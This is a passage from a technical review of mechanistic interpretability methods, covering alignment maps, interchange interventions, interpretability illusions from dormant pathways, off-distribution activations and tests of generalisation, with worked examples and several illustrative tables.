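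The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task around training step 3,000. The eight-layer reversible map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those from before the model could do the task at all. The linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy and was near-perfect only at the end. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps here, but their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may be doing part of the task itself.

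### New names

The test sentences in these experiments were new, but the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the map's training and test data. The flexible map now failed on the untrained model but still performed perfectly on the trained one, where the linear map also still did reasonably well.

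The earlier success on the untrained model had therefore depended on familiar names, as one would expect if the map was acting like a look-up table with no entries for new names. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that some map works for every input, including every possible name. But a researcher has to learn the map from a sample, and an untrained network gives no information about the missing entries. If a learned map also works on inputs unlike those in its sample, the regularity that makes this possible probably comes from the network.

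However, the test covers only one model, one task and one kind of new input, and it distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, not a correct algorithm from an incorrect one. In the experiment with "(p and q) or (q and r)", the wrong algorithm scored high under the flexible map even on inputs the map had not been fitted to. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the fitting data. A larger change in the inputs might have exposed the error, but the paper did not test one.

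### The case for linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to the older "triviality arguments" of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. A common reply was that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if researchers can define the parts however they like.

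One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which seems sensible for several reasons. A rotation was enough to reveal L and R in the trained equality network. Later components can easily read a variable that lies along a direction, since attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying their input by a matrix. Researchers have also used linear methods to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly, but most of the studies looked only for linear structure, which weakens this evidence.

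A variable may be present in a network even if a linear map fails to find it. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the same symbol appears first and third, both copies lie on the same line. The third position then has no separate subspace, so a linear search could fail even though the network stores the sequence.

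Another remedy is to restrict the interventions rather than the shape of the map. In the two-unit circuit, "setting L" means changing both units, and the right value for the second depends on the shapes on the right. A researcher could decide that this doesn't count as an intervention on L, and accept only operations on parts that there is some independent reason to regard as representations. But Geiger and colleagues point out that this restriction needs its own justification. If the aim is only to control the output as the algorithm predicts, the excluded interventions do that perfectly.

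Their own solution is to keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm but deny that implementation is enough for a good explanation. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. If a child correctly judges whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, and we say the child does this by comparing L with R, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Likewise, a good account of a network should predict its behaviour on new inputs and perhaps after further training. A map that follows how the network stores information is more likely to do this than an arbitrary one.

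This reply concedes the formal point and relies on generalisation instead, which the experiment with new names supports. It does not settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task. They also stress that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn, but this was true mainly for the algorithm that stores the first shape. Reversible networks learned maps for the other algorithms well enough to mislead.

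### Which changes of coordinates keep a variable's meaning

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a correct abstraction in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. They find that the only changes of coordinates guaranteed to preserve every abstraction of this kind are reversible changes inside each block, plus reordering of the coordinates. Any change that mixes blocks in another way breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

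Their example uses a map that keeps the second of two bits and replaces the first with a new bit that records whether the two differ. Setting the original first bit to 0 then requires copying the second bit into the new one, so the intervention no longer sets a fixed value. The map for the two-unit circuit has the same fault because it mixes L with the answer.

This result identifies what went wrong in the circuit, but it doesn't resolve the theorem's problem that a flexible map can produce an exact abstraction for almost any algorithm. It assumes that the researcher already has the right blocks and an exact abstraction. It also doesn't favour linear maps. If each neuron is its own block, it rules out an ordinary rotation because the rotation mixes blocks, but it allows any reversible function within a block, however nonlinear.

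Its practical lesson is to intervene on whole blocks rather than interpret single coordinates within them. In a small synthetic test, Zaghw and colleagues transferred such edits from one autoencoder to four others they had trained separately. The edited outputs came close to the intended ones, but this was an easy case because the autoencoders' design matched the process that generated the data.

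Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. Instead of proposing an algorithm, they ask whether two networks use the same one. They hard-coded transformers with six methods for checking whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Their score is near 1 when linear similarity between activations cannot distinguish two sets of variants. It averaged 0.43 among the four methods based on sorting, but 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. Linear comparisons can therefore detect real differences between algorithms, though they don't reveal what the variables are.

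### Choosing a map in practice

There is no general rule for which maps to allow, so a researcher should start with the simplest, individual neurons, then try a rotation, and use a nonlinear map only for a specific reason, such as separate evidence that the network stores position as a magnitude. Reporting the score for every map tried also helps, because readers need to know if IIA is at chance with a rotation but perfect with an eight-layer reversible network.

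The next step is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same data, kind of map, number of dimensions and number of attempts. Suppose a map scores 0.95 on the trained network for a yes-or-no question. If a map also scores 0.90 on the untrained copy, the 0.95 is poor evidence that training produced the variable. The result is more convincing if the score on the untrained copy stays near 0.50.

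A low score on the untrained copy does not show that the algorithm is right. The researcher should also fit rival algorithms to the trained network, as in the test with two recipes for the same answer. If the rivals score just as well, the map is too flexible for the scores to distinguish them.

A comparison between candidates is fair only if they have similar capacity. A candidate with more dimensions, more parameters or longer training may perform better for that reason alone. Ma and colleagues matched their candidates on these points wherever the designs allowed it, and penalized extra capacity they could not match.

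Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, because a complex probe can memorise labels instead of revealing what a network encodes. They tried controlling for memorisation, plotting accuracy against probe complexity, and measuring description length, but never settled on one method.

### Charging for complexity

Description length is the amount of information needed to transmit the data with the help of a model. If the model gives probability *p* to what actually happens, transmitting that outcome takes −ln *p* nats, where a nat is a unit of information. An outcome given probability 0.9 takes 0.11 nats, one given 0.5 takes 0.69, and one given 0.01 takes 4.6, so confident mistakes add far more to the description length than confident correct predictions.

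Ma and colleagues used a "prequential" version, which divides the data into 20 blocks. They fitted each candidate to the earlier blocks, scored its predictions on the next one, and repeated this to the end. A look-up table does badly because memorising old examples doesn't help with a new block unless they have something in common. They also added a penalty for the parameters, plus 0.02 for each active dimension and 0.05 for each gate.

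They used this measure to compare four accounts of how a language model stores a state that later operations will need. Each account predicts the model's answers to those operations.

| Candidate | What it would mean for the register | Qwen2.5-1.5B (nats) | Llama-3-8B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Every operation reads the same code for the value | 1.292 | 1.187 |
| Local | Each operation has its own code | 1.508 | 1.481 |
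| Mixture | A gate combines shared and separate codes, depending on the operation | 1.672 | 1.594 |
| Distributed | Several components hold the value, and none is the main store | 1.981 | 1.863 |

The shared code was shorter than the next-best candidate by 0.216 nats on Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.278) and by 0.294 nats on Llama (0.208 to 0.391). All four candidates preserved the models' later answers about equally well, with average distortions within 0.011 of each other in each model, so the shared code won because it was shorter.

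The size of the shared code's lead depends on the penalties, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They report that it stays ahead over a broad range of settings, but the totals in their main comparison do not show how much of the gap comes from better predictions and how much from lower penalties.

### What a shorter code does not prove

A shorter code is better only than the candidates it was compared with, and a fifth design might be shorter still.

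A more basic problem is that description length measures how economically we can describe a network's behaviour, and the network need not work in the most economical way. Suppose it stores the register's value twice, and "double" reads one copy while "add 2" reads the other. A researcher needs only one copy to predict both answers, so a shared code may well give the shorter description even though the network uses separate ones. When Ma and colleagues tried their method on four small networks built with separate codes, it labelled one of them as shared.

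Interventions can settle this case. If the researcher overwrites the copy that "double" reads and the answer to "add 2" stays the same, the two operations do not share a code, no matter how short their shared description is.

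## Checking that the intervention itself does not create the effect

Overwriting part of a network is informative only if the network then computes its output by a route it also uses in ordinary runs. A swap can produce exactly the predicted output through units that are inactive on every ordinary input. Even a swap along a single direction can do this, so the alignment map doesn't have to be flexible.

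### The right output through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies its input. Given an input *x*, its three hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals *x*. The output doesn't depend on h1. It would change if h2 did, but h2 is zero for every input, so the output gets *x* only from h3.

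Suppose a researcher claims that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents the input and tests the claim with a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5.

1. The hidden units hold (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the donor run.
2. The components along the direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The swap therefore moves the base by 4/√2 along the direction, which adds (2, 2, 0).
3. The altered units hold (3, 2, 1).
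4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The high-level model predicts 5, so the swap counts as a success, as would a swap between any other two inputs. But h3 still holds the value 1 from the base input. The remaining 4 came from h2, which is a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs and that the intervention activates.

Neither h1 nor h2 could do this alone. Swapping h1 gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while swapping h2 replaces a zero with a zero. The mixture works because h1 supplies a difference between the two runs and h2 supplies an influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues call directions like h1 "causally disconnected" and directions like h2 "dormant". For an equal mixture of the two:

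change in output = ½ × (donor minus base along the disconnected direction) × (effect of one unit of the dormant direction)

Here that is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. The objective of distributed alignment search does not favour h3 over this mixture, because swaps along either always succeed.

### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Many such mixtures are possible in a transformer's MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, although activations can still vary along them from one input to the next.

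Makelov and colleagues looked for such a mixture in indirect object identification, the earlier task in which the model must answer with Mary rather than the repeated name, John. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8.

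The donor prompt was the base prompt with the first two names exchanged. If a swap carries over the donor's position signal, the model's output should shift towards "John". To measure this shift, Makelov and colleagues took the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and calculated the share of it that each swap removed. A share of 100% means that the two logits are equal on average, and a higher share means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

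| What they swapped | Share of the preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
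| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The residual stream direction passed both checks.

Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The result also does not depend on what the MLP learned. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that most MLPs between a producer and a consumer will contain such a direction. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations will vary with the variable. Its output weights can write in almost any direction, including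 the one the consumer reads.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping one MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but swapping the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues helped explain this by showing that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that this intervention almost entirely fails without the ignored part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

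### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the check from the table to the copying network and showed that a good direction can also fail it.

They apply the check to h3 itself, the direction (0, 0, 1). Its component (0, −0.4, 0.8) is orthogonal to the output weights, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. The check therefore makes h3 look like an illusion, although it is the one unit that really carries the input.

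The figure of 1.8 arises because the remainder is only about 0.45 long, whereas the swap formula assumes a vector of length one. If we rescale the remainder to length one, the output becomes 5 and the good direction passes, but so does the bad one. This happens because the output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and both remainders become that direction after rescaling. Without rescaling, the bad direction scores 2.6 and so looks better than the good one. The objection therefore holds in this example with or without rescaling.

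Natural activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can have a component along them. A large component of this kind is a reason to investigate the direction, but it isn't enough to reject it.

Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would interpret as finding nothing. They note that an intervention can remove a large share of the preference while barely changing the probabilities. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, about half of the preference is gone. This warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 Small was not near a tie. It preferred the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the logit difference would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal,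 so three components with this much influence would together change the answer.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the donor's answer for that pair, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general.

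Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar results. IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations. They also agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, and disagree mainly about how to describe them.

The copying network has two equally correct descriptions. In one, h3 carries the input and h2 does nothing. The other replaces h1 and h2 with their sum and difference, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The sum then contributes *x* to the output, the difference contributes −*x*, and h3 contributes *x*, so the output is *x* − *x* + *x*. If the input is 1 and we swap in the sum from an input of 5, the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the swap stops two existing contributions from cancelling rather than creating a new pathway. Wu and colleagues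 consider such structure a discovery about the network.

Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this description for the MLP. They consider it unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and because random weights work just as well. They also admit that they assume an MLP is a meaningful unit. If researchers may freely mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, the distinction between real and illusory directions becomes much weaker.

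Which description is better depends on the claim. The swap proves that changing this direction controls the output. Under either description, though, the swap is misleading as evidence that the network uses the direction to pass on the input, because in ordinary runs the direction either works through a silent unit or has its contribution cancelled. The random-weights result is the strongest evidence here that the MLP direction reveals little about what the network learned.

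### Why swaps leave the natural cloud

In the altered copying network, h2 holds 2, a value no input produces, so the activation is off-distribution, like the point outside the disc in the earlier example. Grant and colleagues prove that, for clouds of natural activations of almost any shape, researchers who try enough swaps will produce such points.

If no swap leaves the cloud, then the cloud contains every combination of coordinate values that occur separately in natural activations. To build any such combination, we start from an activation that has the chosen first value, swap in the chosen second value from another activation, and continue through the remaining coordinates. Each swap gives a point in the cloud, so the final combination is in it too. The only convex shape (one without dents or holes) with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

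If activations fill a disc, swapping one coordinate between two of them can produce a point outside the disc, because the largest first coordinate occurs only with a middling second one. Learning a rotation does not help, because a rotated disc is still a disc. Likewise, some subspace swaps must produce activations outside the natural distribution unless every value inside the subspace occurs naturally with every value outside it. A register subspace may not meet this condition if, for instance, the network encodes 7 slightly differently in code and in English.

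The theorem doesn't establish how far typical swaps go, so Grant and colleagues measured this for three common methods. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added the average difference between two conditions to activations and, separately, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they made swaps with a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many dimensions to use.

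Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into the other. For all three methods, the distance between altered and natural activations was greater than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. This shows that divergence is common, but it does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

### When an unnatural activation does no harm

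An unnatural activation is often harmless because what is unusual about it does not affect later layers. Suppose a coordinate is about 1 for small objects and about 5 for large ones, but the rest of the network depends only on whether it is positive. Changing the 5 to a 1 in a run on a large object produces a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

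Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that never affect the output for any activation under consideration. Divergence of this kind does not weaken a claim about which variables control the output. It can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, because the change may alter that layer's activity even if a later layer cancels the effect.

### A silent unit that fires in one case out of two

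To show when divergence does cause harm, Grant and colleagues build a small classifier. Its input is an activation vector with four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and it has three units that set negative values to zero:

- unit 1 computes 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5
- unit 2 computes *b* − 0.5
- unit 3 computes *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

The answer is class A if the three results add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the A average minus the B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

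| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B, case 1: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B, case 2: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

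Both interventions succeed, so a 100% success rate would not distinguish them. In case 1, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. In case 2, unit 3 stays inactive and the answer comes from unit 1, which also identifies one of the natural A activations. Both altered activations are unnatural, but only case 1 uses a hidden pathway.

Grant and colleagues then project the altered activations back onto the line segment between the two natural A activations. Both land on its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero and the answer returns to B. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. But no input produces the midpoint either, and it is the only point on the segment that the classifier does not assign to A. The failure after projection is therefore weak evidence for this, especially in case 2,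 where the intervention had used an ordinary unit.

An intervention can also mislead by disrupting a cancellation between units that are already active. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and h1 always equals h2 in ordinary runs, so the first two terms cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping h2 alone produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1, so the swap reproduces the donor's output even though h1 cancels h2's contribution in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

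### A change that appears only in another context

A hidden pathway may have no visible effect in the prompts a researcher tries. Grant and colleagues extend their classifier with a third class, C, and a number *k* that depends on the context. The output for A is now unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3. The output for B is always 0.25, and the output for C is unit 3 + *k* − 1. The classifier chooses the class with the highest output, and chooses A if A and B tie.

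After the case 1 intervention, unit 3 holds 0.5, so A and B both get 0.25 and C gets *k* − 0.5. As long as *k* is at most 0.75, the answer is A and the intervention looks successful. Above that, the answer is C. Without the intervention, unit 3 is inactive and *k* would have to exceed 1.25 for the answer to be C. (The paper uses a more cautious limit of 1, where C's output becomes positive.) At a *k* of 0.9, for example, the intervention produces C, which neither the high-level model nor an ordinary run would give.

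A researcher who tested only contexts with a low *k* would miss the problem. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

### Keeping altered activations close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues also try to reduce divergence while searching for an alignment map. For each swap, the high-level model specifies the values the variables should have afterwards. The researchers average natural activations from inputs with those values to get a target, the counterfactual latent vector. For example, if a swap should leave the register at 7 with the instruction "double", the target is the average activation over ordinary prompts with that value and instruction.

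The counterfactual latent loss penalises altered activations for being far from their targets:

loss = ½ × (squared distance to the target) − ½ × (cosine similarity to the target)

The researcher multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the usual objective of distributed alignment search. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

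A modified version applies the loss only within the subspaces that represent the variables, and it can replace the usual objective. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, which a small network sorted into ten classes. Along the meaningful dimensions, the average distance from natural activations was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the new loss. IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively, so the difference would have been hard to detect from IIA alone.

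Less divergence also correlated with better performance on new classes. In a separate experiment, they divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, fitted a map on each group and tested it on the other. The new loss gave higher IIA on the held-out group than the usual objective. Across 30 fitted maps, divergence during fitting accounted for 73% of the variance in held-out IIA.

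That is a strong correlation but a small effect. The slope was −0.34, so the difference between distances of 0.032 and 0.007 corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The 30 maps came from three training objectives, which may have affected accuracy in other ways. The task was also small and artificial, so the result does not show that the loss would improve generalisation in a language model.

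A more basic limitation is that an average of natural activations need not be natural. In the four-entry example, the target for class A would be the average of its two activations, and the classifier assigns that midpoint to B. Grant and colleagues stress that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

### Amplifying image filters

Some interventions go far beyond the range of a swap. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, test a network that sorts small images into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. Each of its 224 filters produces a map of where a particular local pattern appears in the image. The researchers built a searchable catalogue of what each filter responds to, called the Manifestation Unit Protocol. They then tested whether the filters it lists for a class are enough to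 make the network output that class.

For each pair of a starting class and a target class, they took the eight filters that respond most selectively to the target and amplified them by a factor of 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the network's answer changed to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. Of 270 trials, 76.3% succeeded, compared with 6.7% when they amplified eight random filters.

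The factor multiplies the filter's own map for the current image, after the network has set negative values to zero, rather than a difference between two classes or a number of standard deviations. A filter with no response therefore stays at zero whatever the factor, and a weak response may remain within its normal range, but a typical response will not. One filter that the paper describes has a mean activation of 0.128 and a range from 0 to 0.31. A factor of 30 would raise its mean response to 3.84, about 12 times the top of that range, and a factor of 70 would raise it to almost 9. To stay within the range at a factor of 30, the response would have to start at about 0.01 or less.

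The default factor for interactive use is 1.5, which would raise the same mean response to only 0.19. But the success rate had already fallen to 44% at a factor of 10, from about 80% at 70 and above. For 25 pairs of classes, every factor up to 100 failed. The researchers then tried other settings, including factors of up to 1,000, and succeeded with 23 of these pairs. They keep 76.3% as their main result because they found these settings after seeing which pairs had failed.

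The comparison with random filters shows that the choice of filters matters, but it does not rule out that strong amplification disrupts the network in general. Only a change to one particular class counted as a success, so we cannot tell from the 6.7% how often amplifying random filters changed the answer to some other class. The random filters were amplified by the same factor, but their responses may have changed by a different amount, because the factor multiplies whatever response is already there.

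Chouman and colleagues have better evidence that the network relies on these filters for ordinary images. They set the eight filters for a class to zero on images that the network had classified correctly, and accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for random filters. These filters can at least take the value zero naturally, though perhaps not all eight at once.

Together, the experiments support the claim that the filters matter for their classes and that a large increase in their activations pushes the answer in the expected direction. They do not establish that the filters suffice at the strength they have on a real image. A more direct test would copy the eight maps from an image of a dog into a run on an image of a truck and check whether the network answers "dog".

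### Checks to run

After a successful intervention, a researcher can start by measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones. The natural activations should come from inputs with the values that the intervention is meant to produce, and the distance between two separate samples of them provides a baseline. The researcher can also list any units that are active after the intervention but silent in all the natural runs. In the four-entry example, this list would contain unit 3 in case 1 and be empty in case 2, even though the distance from the class A average is the same in both. Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that a small distance doesn't prove that the intervention didn't create the effect.

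Next, the researcher can project the altered activation back towards the natural activations. Grant and colleagues suggest taking its nearest natural neighbours from the intended class, finding the main directions along which they vary, and projecting onto those. If the effect survives, it probably does not depend on the unnatural part. If it disappears, the projected point may itself be unnatural, so the researcher should check how the network responds to it. The researcher can also add the part that the projection removed to other natural activations. If this never changes the output, that part is probably harmless.

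Another check is to swap the whole component. If one direction in an MLP has a large effect but swapping the entire MLP has none, the direction probably works through a dormant pathway or by disturbing a cancellation. This check works only if the component excludes the real route. In the copying network, swapping all three units gives 5 because they include h3, while swapping only h1 and h2 leaves the output at 1 and reveals the problem. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because an earlier component cannot bypass the stream at the same token position. Blocking particular routes between components can provide more direct evidence.

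Finally, the researcher should repeat the same intervention in several contexts. If a swap sets the register to 7, the network should answer 14 to "double", 9 to "add 2" and no to "is it even", whether the instruction follows immediately or after an unrelated sentence. The altered activation should be identical each time, so that any unexpected answer comes from how the rest of the network responds to it.

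## Testing sufficiency outside the fitting distribution

Once these checks have ruled out an obvious artefact, the researcher can test whether the representation still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. The test inputs should differ in details such as names, as well as in kind. In the experiment on Mary and John, for example, a flexible map seemed to work on an untrained network until the researchers tested it on names that weren't used to fit it.

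### The procedure

1. Freeze the map, including its layer, token position and number of dimensions.
2. Choose several kinds of shift and, for each, measure how accurately the network does the task without any intervention.
3. Swap the representation, and nothing else, from donor runs into base runs.
4. Calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) separately for each kind of shift.
5. Compare the fall in IIA with the fall in the network's own accuracy.

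Freezing the map includes deciding in advance which token position should hold the representation in the new inputs. If the register subspace was found at the last token of an English sentence, its natural counterpart in code is the last token of the line "r = 7". A researcher who tries every token in that line and keeps the best one has fitted part of the map to the new inputs.

The network's accuracy must be measured on matched prompts, which combine the donor's value with the base's instruction. In the earlier example, a swap puts a 7 into a run that doubles 3 and should produce 14. With code prompts, this can happen only if the network can double a 7 written in code, and it might fail to do so even if it answers both original prompts correctly.

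### When the network itself fails

The figures below are invented. Each row represents 100 swaps that use only "add 2" and "double". Each donor's value differs from the base's, so a swap with no effect would score about zero.

| Test prompts | Network's accuracy on matched prompts | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the fitting distribution | 98% | 95% |
| New English sentence patterns | 97% | 93% |
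| Code, such as "r = 7" | 96% | 41% |
| English with many typing errors | 60% | 57% |
| Newly invented symbols for the digits | 11% | 9% |

The subspace passes on new sentence patterns, since a drop of two points is within the noise for 100 swaps. It fails on code, where the network can still double a 7 but the subspace found on English prompts no longer carries the information the network needs to do so.

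The overall success rate with typing errors is poor, but it includes swaps whose matched prompts the network answers incorrectly. Suppose 55 of the 57 successes come from the 60 swaps whose matched prompts it answers correctly. The success rate among those 60 is 92%, close to the original 95%, so the subspace mostly works when the network answers the matched prompt correctly.

Separating the swaps doesn't help with the invented symbols. There are ten possible values, so an accuracy of 11% is about what guessing would give, and the few correct answers are probably lucky. Suppose the prompt defines ◇ as 3 and ◆ as 7, but the network answers 8 when asked to double ◆. The researcher inserts the subspace from a ◆ run into a run that doubles ◇, and the network again answers 8. The high-level model predicts 14, so the swap counts as a failure. But the network may have represented ◆ as 4, in which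 case the subspace carried that value correctly and the failed swap isn't evidence against the subspace.

### Comparing the network with itself

One way around this problem is to compare the network's answers with its own unaltered answers instead of the correct ones. Ma and colleagues do this with a measure they call future-signature distortion. They compress the activation stored at the end of the prefix into a code and rebuild an activation from that code alone. They then compare the network's output distributions for the original and rebuilt activations:

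distortion = average, over later operations, of JS(output from the original activation, output from the rebuilt activation)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2,

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and highest when they have no outcome in common. The maximum is ln 2 (0.693 nats), or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

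Suppose the register holds 7 and, when asked "is it even", the network gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" a probability of 0.1. With the rebuilt activation, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The average of the two distributions is 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is 0.063 nats. If the divergence is 0.02 for "add 2" and 0.10 for "double", the distortion for this state is about 0.06.

This measure doesn't penalise a code for preserving the network's mistakes. But if the network made the same vague guess for every invented symbol, any code would give low distortion, even one that carries no information. The test therefore still needs inputs on which the network responds differently to different states.

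### How the shared code did on new families

When Ma and colleagues fitted the shared code on all three task families, its mean distortion was 0.341 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.328 on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the results of leaving one family out, both for the shared code and for separate codes for each operation. Its second column gives approximate values from the supplement for the shared code when that family was included in the fitting data.

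| Family | Shared code, family included | Shared code, family left out | Separate codes, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 0.31 | 0.372 | 0.413 |
| Programs (registers) | 0.335 | 0.389 | 0.427 |
| Proofs | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.448 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.387 | 0.429 |

The shared code had lower distortion than the separate codes on every family omitted from the fitting data. The difference averaged 0.042, about twice the 0.02 that Ma and colleagues treat as negligible. When the fitting data included all the families, the rival codes had almost the same distortion.

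However, an absolute distortion of 0.34 is not small. It is about half the maximum if the figure is in nats, or a third if it is in bits. For a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.34 nats corresponds to the probability of the original answer falling from about 89% to 11%, and 0.34 bits to a fall from about 83% to 17%. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because real output distributions cover the whole vocabulary, but they make it hard to say that the code closely preserves the network's later behaviour.

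The main comparison includes only the four candidates. It would help to add a reference point, such as the distortion from a code that carries no information about the state. The shared code's score of 0.34 would mean little if this empty code scored 0.36, but would show that the shared code preserves a good deal if the empty code scored 0.65. The reference also matters because editing one token's vector leaves the earlier tokens intact. The register's value could still reach later tokens from those, which would keep distortion low however poor the code was.

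The paper's figures for the hardest family are also inconsistent. Its main table gives a worst-family distortion of 0.358 for the shared code on Qwen (95% confidence interval 0.341 to 0.372), but the supplement gives about 0.395 for proofs. This affects how we read the test on new families. If 0.395 is right, leaving proofs out of the fitting data raised their distortion by only 0.006, so the code worked almost as well on proofs without being fitted to them. If no family was above 0.358, the increase was at least 0.043.

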